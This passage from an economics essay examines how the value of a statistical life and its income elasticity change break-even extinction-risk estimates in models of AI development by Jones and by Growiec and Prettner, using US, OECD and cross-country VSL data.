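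If γ is known to be at least 2, v becomes the larger source of uncertainty. Raising γ from 2 to 3 divides the growth-only answer by a little under three, while raising v from 1 to 10 divides it by five or more. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a blog post that reworks the break-even calculation, reports that measured values of γ are around 1.5. At γ = 1.5, the growth-only answer falls from 44% at v = 1 to 11% at v = 10.

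When AI halves mortality and γ is 2 or more, neither parameter matters nearly as much, but the value placed on a larger population can still matter a lot. harsimony keeps Jones's v of 6 and supposes that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. If each additional person counts in full, the break-even risk is 52%. If additional people count for less as the population grows, it falls to 36% with a logarithmic formula and to 8% with a more strongly curved one. This range is much wider than the 28% to 44% from varying v between 1 and 10 with mortality halved.

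### Whether recent papers vary the value of life

Whenever Jones changes the curvature, γ, he also chooses a new ū to keep v at 6. Without that adjustment, changing γ can also change the value of life by a very large amount. This happens in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), which compares a future with 1.75% annual growth to one in which AI takes over the economy and either kills everyone at once or raises growth to between 5% and 40% a year.

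They vary growth, the discount rate and curvature (θ), but they do not vary the value of life separately. In their preferred case, with θ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the break-even risk is 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the results table and the later discussion support 0.28%.) They conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would tolerate almost no risk of extinction.

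Their utility formula has no adjustable constant like ū. Utility is zero when consumption is at the minimum needed to survive, and they measure consumption as a multiple of that minimum, so the value of life depends on θ and how far above the minimum people start. Their results imply a starting level of about 47,000 times the minimum, which looks like yearly consumption in dollars with a minimum of $1. For θ = 1.5, v is 2 × (√47,000 − 1), or about 430. A year of life would then be worth about $17 million to someone who consumes $40,000 a year, compared with $250,000 in Jones's calibration.

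This value of v is inferred from their results, but it reproduces the 0.28%. The next table shows the same case with only v changed, to 6.

| θ | Implied v | Break-even risk in Growiec and Prettner | Recalculated with v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

Growiec and Prettner's break-even risk falls by a factor of nearly 40,000 between θ = 1 and θ = 2, but by a factor of only about 8 if v is held at 6. Most of the apparent effect of risk aversion in their results therefore comes from a value of life far above anything US agencies use. In their preferred case, they find that AI would be worth developing despite certain extinction only if the extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. With v = 6, the minimum is 63 years.

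With a break-even risk of 16%, the model no longer supports the claim that almost any risk is too much. But some AI experts fear a risk well above 16%, so the recalculation does not show that AI is safe enough to build.

Growiec and Prettner's calculations also leave out a mortality benefit that could make the answer depend less on the value of life. They discuss AI that lowers the risk of extinction from other causes, such as pandemics or asteroids, and treat this as equivalent to Jones's case of AI that cures diseases. They argue that these other extinction risks are tiny compared with the risk from AI. That may be right, but Jones's benefit comes from preventing ordinary deaths, and in his model 1% of people die that way every year.

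The value of life would not matter for some questions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that halting development is not safe if a dangerous technology already exists. Further development may produce ways to control it, and greater wealth makes society more willing to pay for safety. They find no trade-off between consumption and cumulative risk up to some rate of growth, so faster development would be better at any v. Above that rate there is a trade-off, and v matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also avoids the need for a value of life, by minimizing the probability of catastrophe within a fixed limit on the services that customers lose.

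Jones's 2025 paper on spending varies the value of life directly, but it estimates how much to spend on safety if AI is coming anyway, so it has no break-even risk. He finds that the best level of spending is 8.3% of GDP a year at $5 million per life, 15.8% at $10 million and 20.2% at $15 million. He also runs 10 million simulations with values drawn from that range. He includes the low end because existing estimates may be too high, and the high end to account for benefits of AI such as longer lives.

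## What is a life valued at in the United States and elsewhere?

Jones's range of $5 million to $15 million covers the values that US agencies use. Values differ far more between countries. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) puts the value of a life at $45,000 in Burundi and $18.3 million in Bermuda. Both figures come from scaling a US value by the country's average income, not from surveying people there. Analysts often use this method where good local studies are missing, so the US evidence also affects the values used for other countries.

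### Where the US values come from

Most US estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers each year, and employers have to pay $1,000 a year more to fill it. For each extra expected death, 10,000 workers receive an extra $1,000 each, so the VSL is $10 million. Real jobs differ in other ways too, so economists use statistics to separate the effect of fatal risk on wages from those of other factors, such as injury risk and workers' characteristics.

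The method needs good data on deaths at work. A study that uses only the average risk in construction assigns administrative assistants and forklift operators the same risk, as Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019) point out in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*. Such errors tend to make the estimated VSL too low. Viscusi and Masterman prefer studies that use the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, a complete count of workplace deaths in the United States. Those studies average $11.1 million. After correcting for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to leave out results that look implausible, they arrive at $9.6 million in 2015 dollars.

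The US Department of Transportation (DOT) values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to the version of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) that took effect in March 2026. DOT still uses the method it adopted in 2013 and raises the value for inflation and growth in real incomes, so the increase does not come from new studies.

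The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends valuing a life at $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, while the Department of Transportation's value for 2022 is $12.5 million. EPA's figure is the mean of a distribution fitted to 26 estimates, which range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million (*Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates*, EPA, 2024). *Revisiting EPA's Value per Statistical Life* (Cropper, Joiner and Krupnick, 2024) traces these estimates to 17 wage studies and five surveys from 1974 to 1991. EPA concedes that the studies "may rely on obsolete preferences for risk and income".

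Jones's v of 6 fits these official values fairly well. Spreading DOT's $14.2 million over 40 years gives $355,000 a year, which is 6.3 times the $56,000 of annual consumption in his later paper. The same calculation with EPA's $10.7 million gives a v of about 4.8, or slightly more after adjusting for inflation since 2022.

In January 2026, EPA stopped putting a money value on the deaths its rules prevent by reducing fine particles and ozone. *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026) dates the change to 12 January, when EPA released its analysis of a rule on combustion turbines. EPA argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agency plans to resume the valuations once its models meet "rigorous" standards,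 and that a spokesperson denied that leaving out the money value means ignoring people's health.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) reject EPA's reasoning in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. Hubbell led the EPA team that built the agency's software for estimating health benefits. They argue that EPA has reported the uncertainty in its benefit estimates for decades, and that the new analysis still puts a figure on companies' costs, which are also uncertain. EPA didn't replace the $10.7 million with another value of a life, but a death with no dollar value counts as zero when an analyst adds up costs and benefits in dollars.

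EPA also uses the same value for everyone in the United States. Under its rules, analysts may raise the VSL as incomes grow over time, but may not give richer Americans a higher value than poorer ones alive at the same time. Most international studies, by contrast, give people in richer countries higher values.

### Carrying a US value to another country

Economists call this procedure benefit transfer. For a country i, the formula is

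V_i = V_US × (y_i / y_US)^ε

where V is the VSL, y is average income, and ε is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%.

The table uses a US value of a life of $10 million, a US income of $60,000, and a country with one-sixth of that income, or $10,000. The last column shows what an average person would pay to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death.

| | Value of a life | Value divided by yearly income | Payment to remove the risk |
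|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $10 million | 167 | $1,000 (1.7% of income) |
| Poorer country, ε = 0.8 | $2.4 million | 238 | $238 (2.4%) |
| Poorer country, ε = 1 | $1.7 million | 167 | $167 (1.7%) |
| Poorer country, ε = 1.5 | $0.7 million | 68 | $68 (0.7%) |

The poorer country has a lower VSL in every case, but the ratio of VSL to income rises at ε = 0.8, stays the same at ε = 1 and falls at ε = 1.5. Dividing both sides of the formula by income shows why:

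V_i / y_i = (V_US / y_US) × (y_i / y_US)^(ε−1)

A lower income raises the ratio when ε is below 1, because the exponent is then negative, and reduces it when ε is above 1. If consumption is proportional to income and people have the same number of years left, v changes in the same way as this ratio, so ε can affect a verdict on AI.

There is good reason to expect ε to be above 1 between rich and poor countries, because poorer people have to spend a larger share of their income on necessities, which leaves a smaller share for safety. Many of them could not afford the unadjusted US value. At that value, someone who lives on $1,000 a year would have to give up her entire income to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death.

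### Viscusi and Masterman's estimates

To estimate ε, Viscusi and Masterman collected 953 VSL estimates from 68 studies of wages. Of these, 763 came from 43 US studies, and the other 190 came from 25 studies covering 13 other countries and territories. They fitted this equation:

ln VSL = β0 + β1 × ln income + βs

Because the equation uses logarithms, β1 is the elasticity, the percentage rise in the VSL that goes with a 1% rise in income. Each article has its own constant, βs, so an article whose methods produce high values throughout does not distort the result. The elasticity therefore comes from income differences between estimates in the same article, not from directly comparing, say, Pakistan with Switzerland.

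Publication bias can distort the elasticity as well as the average VSL. Imprecise estimates should fall above and below the true value equally often, so if the published estimates are mostly high, some low ones are probably missing. Viscusi and Masterman made the problem slightly worse by dropping 72 negative estimates, because a negative number has no logarithm. To correct for both the publication bias and the dropped estimates, they added each estimate's standard error (a measure of its imprecision) to the equation.

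After the correction, ε is 0.52 in the US studies and 1.10 in the others. Without it, the figures are 0.72 and 1.08. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected non-US estimate is 0.81 to 1.39, or 0.96 to 1.25 if the calculation allows for correlation between estimates from the same article. Viscusi and Masterman use 1.0 to calculate values for other countries because it is simple and their results do not rule it out.

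They also estimated ε at different levels of the VSL and found that it is about 2.6 at the 5th percentile and 0.35 at the 95th. This suggests that ε is higher where people are poorer, but the evidence is indirect because a VSL estimate can be low for reasons other than low income. When they tested directly whether ε changes with income, they found no significant effect.

The next table shows the value of a life that different elasticities imply for the average country in each World Bank income group, based on a US value of $9.6 million.

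| Country group | Average income | ε = 0.52 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.10 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | $621 | $931,000 | $107,000 | $67,000 | $1,000 |
| Lower-middle income | $2,441 | $1.9 million | $420,000 | $304,000 | $18,000 |
| Upper-middle income | $7,146 | $3.3 million | $1.2 million | $995,000 | $157,000 |
| High income | $37,173 | $7.8 million | $6.4 million | $6.1 million | $4.2 million |

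In the poorest group, using the non-US elasticity instead of the US one divides the value of a life by 14. With an elasticity of 2, a life in this group is worth less than two years' income, which is hard to believe because these people can expect to live for decades.

With ε at 1, a life is valued at $1.4 million in China, $485,000 in Nigeria and $275,000 in India. Jones's model gives a death in Lagos the same weight as one in Los Angeles, but at these values the death in Lagos would count for about a twentieth as much.

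Viscusi and Masterman's values are often higher than those governments have chosen. Their value for the United Kingdom is about $7.5 million, while the country's transport department used $2.3 million in 2015. For Australia, their value is $10.3 million, compared with an official $2.7 million. For Colombia, their value of $1.2 million is close to the official $1.1 million. The difficulty of studying poor countries cannot explain the gaps for the United Kingdom and Australia. Either those governments undervalue safety or a value based on American wages is too high for other rich countries.

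### Guidance for low- and middle-income countries

Robinson and colleagues looked for studies carried out in 172 countries that had been low- or middle-income at some time in the previous 20 years. They found 26 usable studies from 15 of these countries. All 15 were middle- or high-income by the time of the review, so none of the studies came from a country that was still poor.

Seventeen of the studies asked people what they would pay for safety, and nine used wages. People answering the surveys may not understand the probabilities. A woman who would pay $50 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk should pay about $100 to remove a 2 in 10,000 risk. If she offers $50 for both, her VSL is $500,000 by the first question and $250,000 by the second. Only ten of the 18 surveys in these studies checked whether people offered more to remove larger risks. In six of the ten, the amounts differed significantly,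 though often by less than the difference in risk would justify.

Robinson and colleagues then set aside 12 of the 27 estimates as implausible, because the VSL was either less than 20 times national income per person or well above the US ratio of about 160. The remaining 15 implied values of ε between 1.1 and 2.6, with a mean of 1.5.

That mean depends partly on which estimates they excluded. A poorer country has a higher ratio of VSL to income than the United States only if ε is below 1, so dropping the high ratios removed every estimate that implied an ε below 1. The exclusions are reasonable if poor people cannot plausibly spend a larger share of their income on safety than Americans do, but then the result is not independent evidence that ε is above 1.

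For policy analysis, they recommend a default ε of 1.5, starting from a US VSL of 160 times income. The value should never fall below 20 times income, because an average adult has at least 20 years left and should value her life at more than her future earnings. (With exactly 20 years left and consumption equal to income, this floor matches Rosen's lower limit of 1 for v.) They also ask analysts to test values of 100 and 160 times income. The lower value comes from a 2012 review of surveys, conducted by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

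| Income per person | ε = 1.5 | 100 times income | 160 times income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| $5,000 | $240,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| $10,000 | $670,000 | $1 million | $1.6 million |
| $25,000 | $2.7 million | $2.5 million | $4 million |

The highest value is 1.6 times the lowest at an income of $25,000 and eight times the lowest at $1,000. The uncertainty is therefore greatest for the people least like those in the original studies.

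### Newer estimates

*Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, which replaced the OECD's 2012 review in 2025, uses only studies from 2009 onwards. It puts the average VSL at about $1 million in low- and middle-income countries and $7.1 million to $8.5 million in richer ones. The higher figure is its value for the United States in 2022 dollars, a third less than DOT's for the same year.

OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, a chapter of the same report, recommends using an ε of 1 and also testing 1.5 for low- and middle-income countries. Raising ε from 1 to 1.5 lowers Tanzania's VSL from $240,000 to $127,000. The choice of ε matters less here than in Viscusi and Masterman's table, partly because the OECD starts from an average for low- and middle-income countries, whose incomes are closer to Tanzania's than US incomes are.

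That average still covers a wide range of countries. The OECD combined low-, lower-middle- and upper-middle-income countries because there were too few studies to treat them separately. Its values also jump at the border between groups. A country with income of $13,485 per person would have a VSL of $1.7 million if it counted as high-income and $1.1 million if it didn't. The OECD suggests using a value in between.

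Estimates of how the VSL changes over time vary even more. OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* cites a survey in China that researchers repeated after 11 years. The VSL had risen 25-fold. If income growth explained all of the increase, the income elasticity (ε) would be about 3. EPA has used elasticities of 0.08, 0.4 and 1 to adjust its value for future income growth.

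### Why the values for poor countries are so uncertain

More local studies would help only if they were independent of the US results. In Viscusi and Masterman's data, the average value of a statistical life is $15.6 million outside the United States and $13 million within it, even though average income is about 30% lower outside. They attribute this to publication bias, arguing that researchers elsewhere use US values to judge what is believable and that estimates far below those values are less likely to be published. Viscusi and Masterman therefore prefer to scale a US value even where local estimates exist.

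The income figures are also a problem, because analysts normally use national income per person in the formula, and the people in a study may have much higher or lower incomes. Robinson and colleagues found ten studies that reported individual incomes. Average income in these studies ranged from 29% to 290% of the national figure, and in four of them it differed from that figure by more than half.

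Analysts also have to decide how to convert incomes into dollars. In 2015, India's income per person was $1,600 at exchange rates and $6,060 at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for India's lower prices. With ε at 1, the VSL is $275,000 using exchange rates, as in Viscusi and Masterman's list, and about $970,000 using purchasing power and Robinson and colleagues' ratio of 160. Both are between 160 and 175 times an average Indian's yearly income, so they imply a similar trade-off between money and safety for Indians. But in a global total, one American life counts as much as 35 Indian lives at exchange rates and about ten at purchasing power.

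If ε is 1.5, the conversion also changes the ratio of VSL to income. The US ratio of 160 would give India a ratio of 27 with incomes compared at exchange rates, or 52 at purchasing power parity.

Even with better data, VSL estimates would still be lower for poor people, because they have less money to spend on safety. Whether a low VSL should make a death count for less is an ethical question.

### Two kinds of global average

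A global VSL can mean either the average of everyone's VSL or the VSL of a person with average income. To get the population-weighted average, an analyst multiplies each country's VSL by its share of the world's population and adds up the results. This is the average to use for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because multiplying it by the world's population gives the total value of the lives lost.

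To get the VSL of a person with average income, the analyst averages incomes and then applies the transfer formula once. Applying the formula to each income and then averaging the VSLs gives the same result only if the income elasticity, ε, is 1. Suppose a fifth of the world's people have the US income of $60,000 and a VSL of $10 million, and everyone else has a tenth of that income. Average income is then $16,800.

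| ε | Average of everyone's VSL | VSL of a person with average income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $3.3 million | $3.6 million |
| 1 | $2.8 million | $2.8 million |
| 1.5 | $2.3 million | $1.5 million |

With ε at 1.5, the VSL rises faster than income, so the rich fifth raises the average VSL by more than it raises average income. Using the VSL of a person with average income would therefore understate the total by about a third.

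The OECD's global VSL is $2.7 million. The OECD calculates it from the average income per person across the world's population, and because it uses an ε of 1, the result is also the average VSL. The average in the underlying studies, before adjusting for income, was higher, at $5.5 million, because the countries studied were richer than the world as a whole. The OECD also calculates averages that give every country equal weight, so Luxembourg affects the result as much as India. Those averages might suit a decision in which each country has one vote, but they don't suit a count of lives.

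Most people earn less than the average because a small number of very high incomes raise it. The OECD estimates the VSL of a household with median income by multiplying the average VSL by the ratio of median to mean income. It had no worldwide ratio, so it used the US ratio of 80%, which gives about $2.2 million. Incomes differ more across the world than within the United States, so the true global value is probably lower.

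### The value of a life and the cost of saving one

Some charities that work in poor countries are said to save a life for roughly $5,000. This cost depends on factors such as the price of a mosquito net and the number of deaths each net prevents. Cheaper nets would lower the cost of saving a life without making people value their own survival any less.

Viscusi and Masterman's average value of a life in low-income countries is $107,000, so a charity that saves a life there for $5,000 produces benefits worth about 21 times the cost. It would break even if a life were valued at $5,000.

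Using the cost of saving a life in place of the value of a life would badly distort a growth-risk model. For someone with 40 years left and Jones's $40,000 of yearly consumption, valuing her life at $5,000 would make v about 0.003, meaning she would give up a year of her life for a little over one day's consumption.

The cost of saving a life matters when a donor or a government could spend the same money elsewhere. A US rule that costs $10 million for each death it averts breaks even at a $10 million VSL. Charities that save a life for $5,000 could save 2,000 people with the same money, as long as they could spend that much more without their costs rising.

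## Does scaling life values to income change the verdict?

With an income elasticity (ε) of 1, Viscusi and Masterman value a life in Nigeria at about a twentieth of a life in the United States. A Nigerian's gains from AI would also be smaller in dollars than an American's, and if they are smaller by the same factor, the verdict on AI stays the same.

An American who consumes $40,000 a year and values a year of life at $240,000 has a life-to-consumption ratio, v, of 6. An AI that raises her consumption by 10% for a year is worth $4,000 to her, and a 1% chance of losing that year is an expected loss of $2,400. At ε = 1, a man in a poorer country who consumes $4,000 a year values a year of life at $24,000. The same AI is worth $400 to him, and the same risk is an expected loss of $240. Both gain $10 for every $6 of expected loss.

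When ε = 1, v is the same at every income. Jones's break-even risks depend on v, curvature (γ), growth, mortality and the discount rate, none of which is an amount of money. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, his break-even risk of 4.9%, or 29% if mortality also halves, therefore applies to any country with the same v and the same growth, mortality and discount rates, whatever its income.

The US results carry over to the world in this way only if AI raises all incomes by the same percentage and improves survival in the same proportion everywhere. Consumption must also be the same share of income in every country, and people must have about the same number of years left to live.

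### When ε is above or below 1

At other elasticities, v changes with income in the same way as the ratio of VSL to income. If ε is above 1, v is lower in poor countries, so consumption gains count for more there and the break-even risk is higher. The break-even risk is lower there if ε is below 1.

The table applies this to a country with one-sixth of US income. The break-even risks are recalculated from Jones's formula with γ = 2, assuming AI brings infinite consumption.

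| ε | v | Break-even risk, mortality stays at 1% | Break-even risk, mortality halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 5.2% | 28.9% |
| 1 | 6 | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | 14.5% | 35.9% |

If growth is the only benefit, a 10% risk is too high for this country at ε = 1 but worth taking at ε = 1.5. The verdict changes at an ε of about 1.23. Viscusi and Masterman's 95% confidence interval for countries other than the United States, 0.81 to 1.39, includes that value, so their evidence can't settle the verdict. If mortality halves, a 10% risk is worth taking at all three elasticities.

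A high ε can raise the break-even risk only so far, because v cannot fall below 1, Rosen's lower limit. At ε = 1.5, v reaches that limit in a country with 1/36 of US income. At v = 1 and γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of 25% if mortality stays the same and 43.8% if it halves, which are the highest break-even risks that income scaling can produce in this case.

### One catastrophe for two regions

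A country cannot choose its own risk of extinction, because a catastrophe would kill people everywhere. Reaching a verdict for the world requires adding up the gains and losses of rich and poor people.

Suppose a richer region has 1 billion people, each with an income of $60,000 and a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $7.2 million, and a poorer region has 7 billion people with incomes of $10,000 each. The richer region's VSL is 120 times income, close to the US ratio in Jones's paper on spending, which uses $10 million per life and output of about $85,000 per person. If no catastrophe occurs, AI gives everyone a single payment of one year's income and averts deaths equal to 2% of each region's population.

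At ε = 1, the VSL in the poorer region is one-sixth of $7.2 million, or $1.2 million. In trillions of dollars, the totals are:

| | Richer region | Poorer region | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption gain | 60 | 70 | 130 |
| Value of averted deaths | 144 | 168 | 312 |
| Value of all lives at risk | 7,200 | 8,400 | 15,600 |

The benefits total $442 trillion and the lives at risk are valued at $15,600 trillion, so the break-even risk is 442/15,600, or 2.83%. This first-order result ignores the small chance that a catastrophe prevents the benefits. Including that chance would lower the break-even risk to 2.76%.

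The averted deaths contribute 2 percentage points to the break-even risk whatever the VSLs are, since AI saves the same share of each region. Only the consumption gain's contribution changes:

| Valuation | VSL in the poorer region | Value of all lives at risk | Contribution of consumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.8 | $1.7 million | $19,200 trillion | 130/19,200 = 0.68% | 2.68% |
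| ε = 1 | $1.2 million | $15,600 trillion | 130/15,600 = 0.83% | 2.83% |
| ε = 1.5 | $490,000 | $10,600 trillion | 130/10,600 = 1.22% | 3.22% |
| Richer region's VSL for everyone | $7.2 million | $57,600 trillion | 130/57,600 = 0.23% | 2.23% |

Without the consumption gain, the break-even risk is 2% in every row. With the gain, a 2.5% risk is worth taking under all three income-scaled valuations, but not if every life is valued at the richer region's VSL.

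The last row combines a rich person's VSL with a poor person's income. Someone with 40 years left and an income of $10,000 would have a v of 18, compared with 3 for someone in the richer region. A v of 18 implies that she would refuse to give up even a month of life to double her income for a year. Nobody has found that poor people think this way. An analyst may still want to count every life equally, but dollars that go to poor people would then also have to count for more, or their income gains would barely affect the total.

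Jones avoids this problem by giving everyone the average American's consumption as well as the American value of life. If all 8 billion people in the example had an income of $60,000 and a VSL of $7.2 million, the break-even risk would be 2.83%, the same as at ε = 1. Correcting the incomes in his model but keeping $10 million for every life would make the result worse.

Adding up dollars also gives rich people more influence on the verdict. At ε = 1.5, the break-even risk is 4.04% for the poorer region alone and 2.83% for the richer region alone. The world figure of 3.22% is closer to the richer region's because that region has an eighth of the people but 68% of the total value of lives. An AI with a 3.5% risk would therefore fail the test for the world but pass in the poorer region, where seven of the 8 billion people live.

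No growth-risk paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report results for both US and worldwide values of a life. Jones's paper on spending uses only US values. Growiec and Prettner give their planner a single consumption total for all of humanity. They describe a formula that would penalize inequality between people, but leave the penalty out of their calculations.

The two-region example also treats every extra dollar as equally valuable to the person who gets it. That is reasonable for one extra year's income spread over a lifetime, but not for a 50-fold rise in consumption, which would have to be valued with a utility function.

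### The elasticity built into Jones's formula

In the calculations so far, ε and γ were separate choices, but Jones's utility function links them. Once he chooses γ and sets the constant ū so that v is 6 for the average American, the formula determines v at every other level of consumption.

The elasticity follows from the value of a year of life, which is u(c)/u′(c), or a year's well-being divided by the well-being from one more dollar. Suppose consumption rises by 1%. Well-being, u, rises by 1/v percent, because v is defined as u/(u′ × c). Marginal utility, u′, falls by γ percent. The ratio therefore rises by the sum of the two:

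ε = γ + 1/v

At US consumption, where v is 6, the implied elasticity is 1.17 for γ = 1, 2.17 for γ = 2 and 3.17 for γ = 3. It is higher for poorer people, whose v is lower. (This is an elasticity with respect to consumption, which equals the income elasticity if people at all incomes consume the same share of what they earn.)

Log utility (γ = 1) fits the evidence well. At US consumption, it implies an income elasticity of the value of life of 1.17, close to the 1.10 that Viscusi and Masterman estimate outside the United States. At a fiftieth of US consumption, Jones's figure for the least developed countries, it implies a v of 2.1 and an elasticity of 1.48, very close to the 1.5 that Robinson and colleagues recommend.

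The fit is much worse for γ = 2. A few estimates are as high as 2.17, but the averages are lower. Even a study by Costa and Kahn that Viscusi and Masterman single out as unusually high found only 1.5 to 1.7. For γ = 3, only the Chinese survey's elasticity of about 3 comes close.

Someone with one-sixth of US consumption, about $6,700 a year, would have a VSL of $1.6 million at ε = 1. But Jones's formula with γ = 2 gives her a VSL of $44,000, less than seven years of her consumption.

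A single utility function cannot have both the low ceiling that makes the model cautious about AI and the elasticity that economists find between countries. For v to be 6 at every income, which makes ε exactly 1, γ would have to be 5/6 and ū would have to be zero. Utility would then have no ceiling, and infinite consumption would again justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones sets γ above 1 to avoid this result.

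The cross-country evidence does not prove that γ is close to 1, though. Viscusi and Masterman point out that life expectancy and social norms about risk and death may also affect a country's VSL. If those differ between rich and poor countries, comparing their VSLs doesn't isolate the effect of income.

### Would poorer people take the gamble?

In a short part of his working paper, Jones writes that people in the poorest countries, and low-income Americans, "would be more willing to undertake gambles with their lives" to reach much higher living standards, and that rich people and those with a high γ would be much less willing.

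Whether poorer people would accept more risk depends on what AI offers. At v = 6, an extra $1,000 is worth about a day and a half of life to someone who consumes $40,000 and 15 days to someone who consumes $4,000. For equal sums of money, poorer people would accept more risk as long as ε is above zero. But AI in his model raises everyone's consumption by the same percentage, so poorer people would accept more risk only if ε is above 1. The evidence that ε is above 1 is weaker, although his formula always implies it when γ is 1 or more.

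In the model of how long to run the AI, 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk make it worth switching on only if v is below 5. Solving the formula for v = 5 gives the level of consumption below which people would proceed:

| γ | Share of average US consumption | Yearly consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | $14,700 |
| 2 | 86% | $34,300 |
| 3 | 92% | $36,800 |

Under the formula, Americans with average consumption or more should therefore never run this AI, while most of the world should run it.

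A higher γ also makes poor people willing to accept more risk, though it makes Americans more cautious. Someone with one-sixth of US consumption would run this AI for 8 years with log utility, at a total extinction risk of 15%. With γ = 2, she would run it for 16 years, at a risk of 28%. This happens because Jones fixes v at 6 for the average American, so a higher γ makes v rise faster as consumption increases above the US average and fall faster as it drops below.

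At the other end of the scale, someone who consumes ten times the US average has a v of 8.3 with log utility and 69 with γ = 2. She would refuse 10% growth at a yearly risk above 1.2% in the first case and 0.14% in the second. By this formula, AI executives should be among the most cautious people. SIEPR quotes Jones as worrying that entrepreneurs who design AI may instead tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner have the same worry about the heads of AI companies and political leaders. If these worries are right, such people must have an unusually low γ or care about something other than their own consumption.

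### Lives that the formula counts as worse than death

The formula fails at low enough incomes because it implies that people would be better off dead. With γ = 2, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a fraction of the US average. Utility falls to zero, the utility of being dead, when c is 1/7, or 14% of the US average, which is $5,700 a year. With γ = 3, utility is 6.5 − 1/(2c²), and the threshold is 28%, or $11,100. With log utility, the threshold is 0.25%, or about $100 a year, so the problem hardly arises.

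Much of humanity is below these lines. In the 2015 figures that Viscusi and Masterman use, average income was 13% of the US level in upper-middle-income countries, 4% in lower-middle-income countries, and 1% in low-income countries. If consumption is proportional to income, γ = 2 implies that the average life in all three groups is worse than death. With γ = 3, average income is below the line in all 129 countries outside the high-income group and in some inside it. Adjusting for lower prices raises India from 3% of US income to about 11%, which is still below the 14% line.

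The formula also gives low values for the lives of earlier Americans. Jones notes that US output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870, so Americans then had about 6% of today's level. He adds that living standards in today's least developed countries are not much above those of most people throughout history. With γ = 2, the formula implies that most of the humans who ever lived would have been better off dead. But people work, farm and look after their health in order to survive, which shows that they consider their lives worth living.

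A negative v also makes a catastrophe count as a gain, because the model calculates the expected loss from an AI by multiplying its risk by v. The model therefore implies that people with a negative v should run a dangerous AI even if it brings no growth, and that a cure that kept them alive would be a harm.

The formula becomes doubtful well before v reaches zero, because v falls below Rosen's lower limit of 1 at 29% of US consumption for γ = 2 and at 48% for γ = 3. The claim that poorer people would accept the 2% yearly risk is therefore believable only for those with 29% to 86% of US consumption if γ = 2, or 48% to 92% if γ = 3. People poorer than that may also want to proceed, but this formula is not good evidence that they would.

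Jones's published results do not have this problem. Everyone in his model starts at US consumption and gets richer, so utility never comes near zero. The problem appears only when someone applies the US calibration to poorer people, as his remark about the poorest countries may prompt readers to do.

Growiec and Prettner's formula rules out negative values because utility is zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive. With a curvature of 2, v equals consumption divided by that minimum, minus 1. For the average American to have a v of 6, she must consume seven times the minimum, which puts the minimum at $5,700 a year. Utility is zero at the same level in Jones's formula, but many people survive on far less. A more realistic minimum of $700 a year would raise the American's v to 56.

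### A separate constant for each region

Another way to avoid negative values is to give each region its own ū, chosen so that the formula matches the value of life there. For γ = 2 the rule is

ū = (v + 1) / c

where v and c are the region's current life-to-consumption ratio and its consumption as a fraction of the US average. For the United States this gives 7. For a region with one-sixth of US consumption and the same v of 6, it gives 42. People in both regions would then make the same choices about AI. For example, at 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, each region would stop the AI after its consumption had risen by 57%.

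This is partly reasonable, because ū stands for whatever makes life worth living apart from the quantity of consumption. Family, friendship and religion do not depend on an American income, so a poor country could have a high ū.

But the repair assumes that the regional difference persists as people get richer. Suppose a woman from the poorer region moves to California and earns enough to consume $40,000 a year. If she keeps her ū of 42, her v rises to 41 and she values a year of life at $1.6 million, while her American neighbour with the same consumption values a year at $240,000. The same gap would appear without migration if AI raised the poorer region to today's US living standards. Yet the reason for choosing ε = 1 was that v does not seem to rise as countries get richer.

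To avoid this, ū would have to change as a region develops. Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* allows for such changes by letting the whole relationship between consumption and well-being differ from year to year. It starts from the same ratio as Jones's formula, so a year's utility equals the value of a life-year multiplied by the marginal utility of a dollar. Interest rates help show how marginal utility changes over time, because people who save are choosing between a dollar now and a dollar later.

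Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, apply this approach to the United States. They find that lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while a standard fixed utility function implies that it only about doubled. This suggests that a formula calibrated in one period can be badly wrong in another. But the estimate is very sensitive to the interest rate. If the right rate is 4 percentage points above the rate on US Treasury bills, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940.

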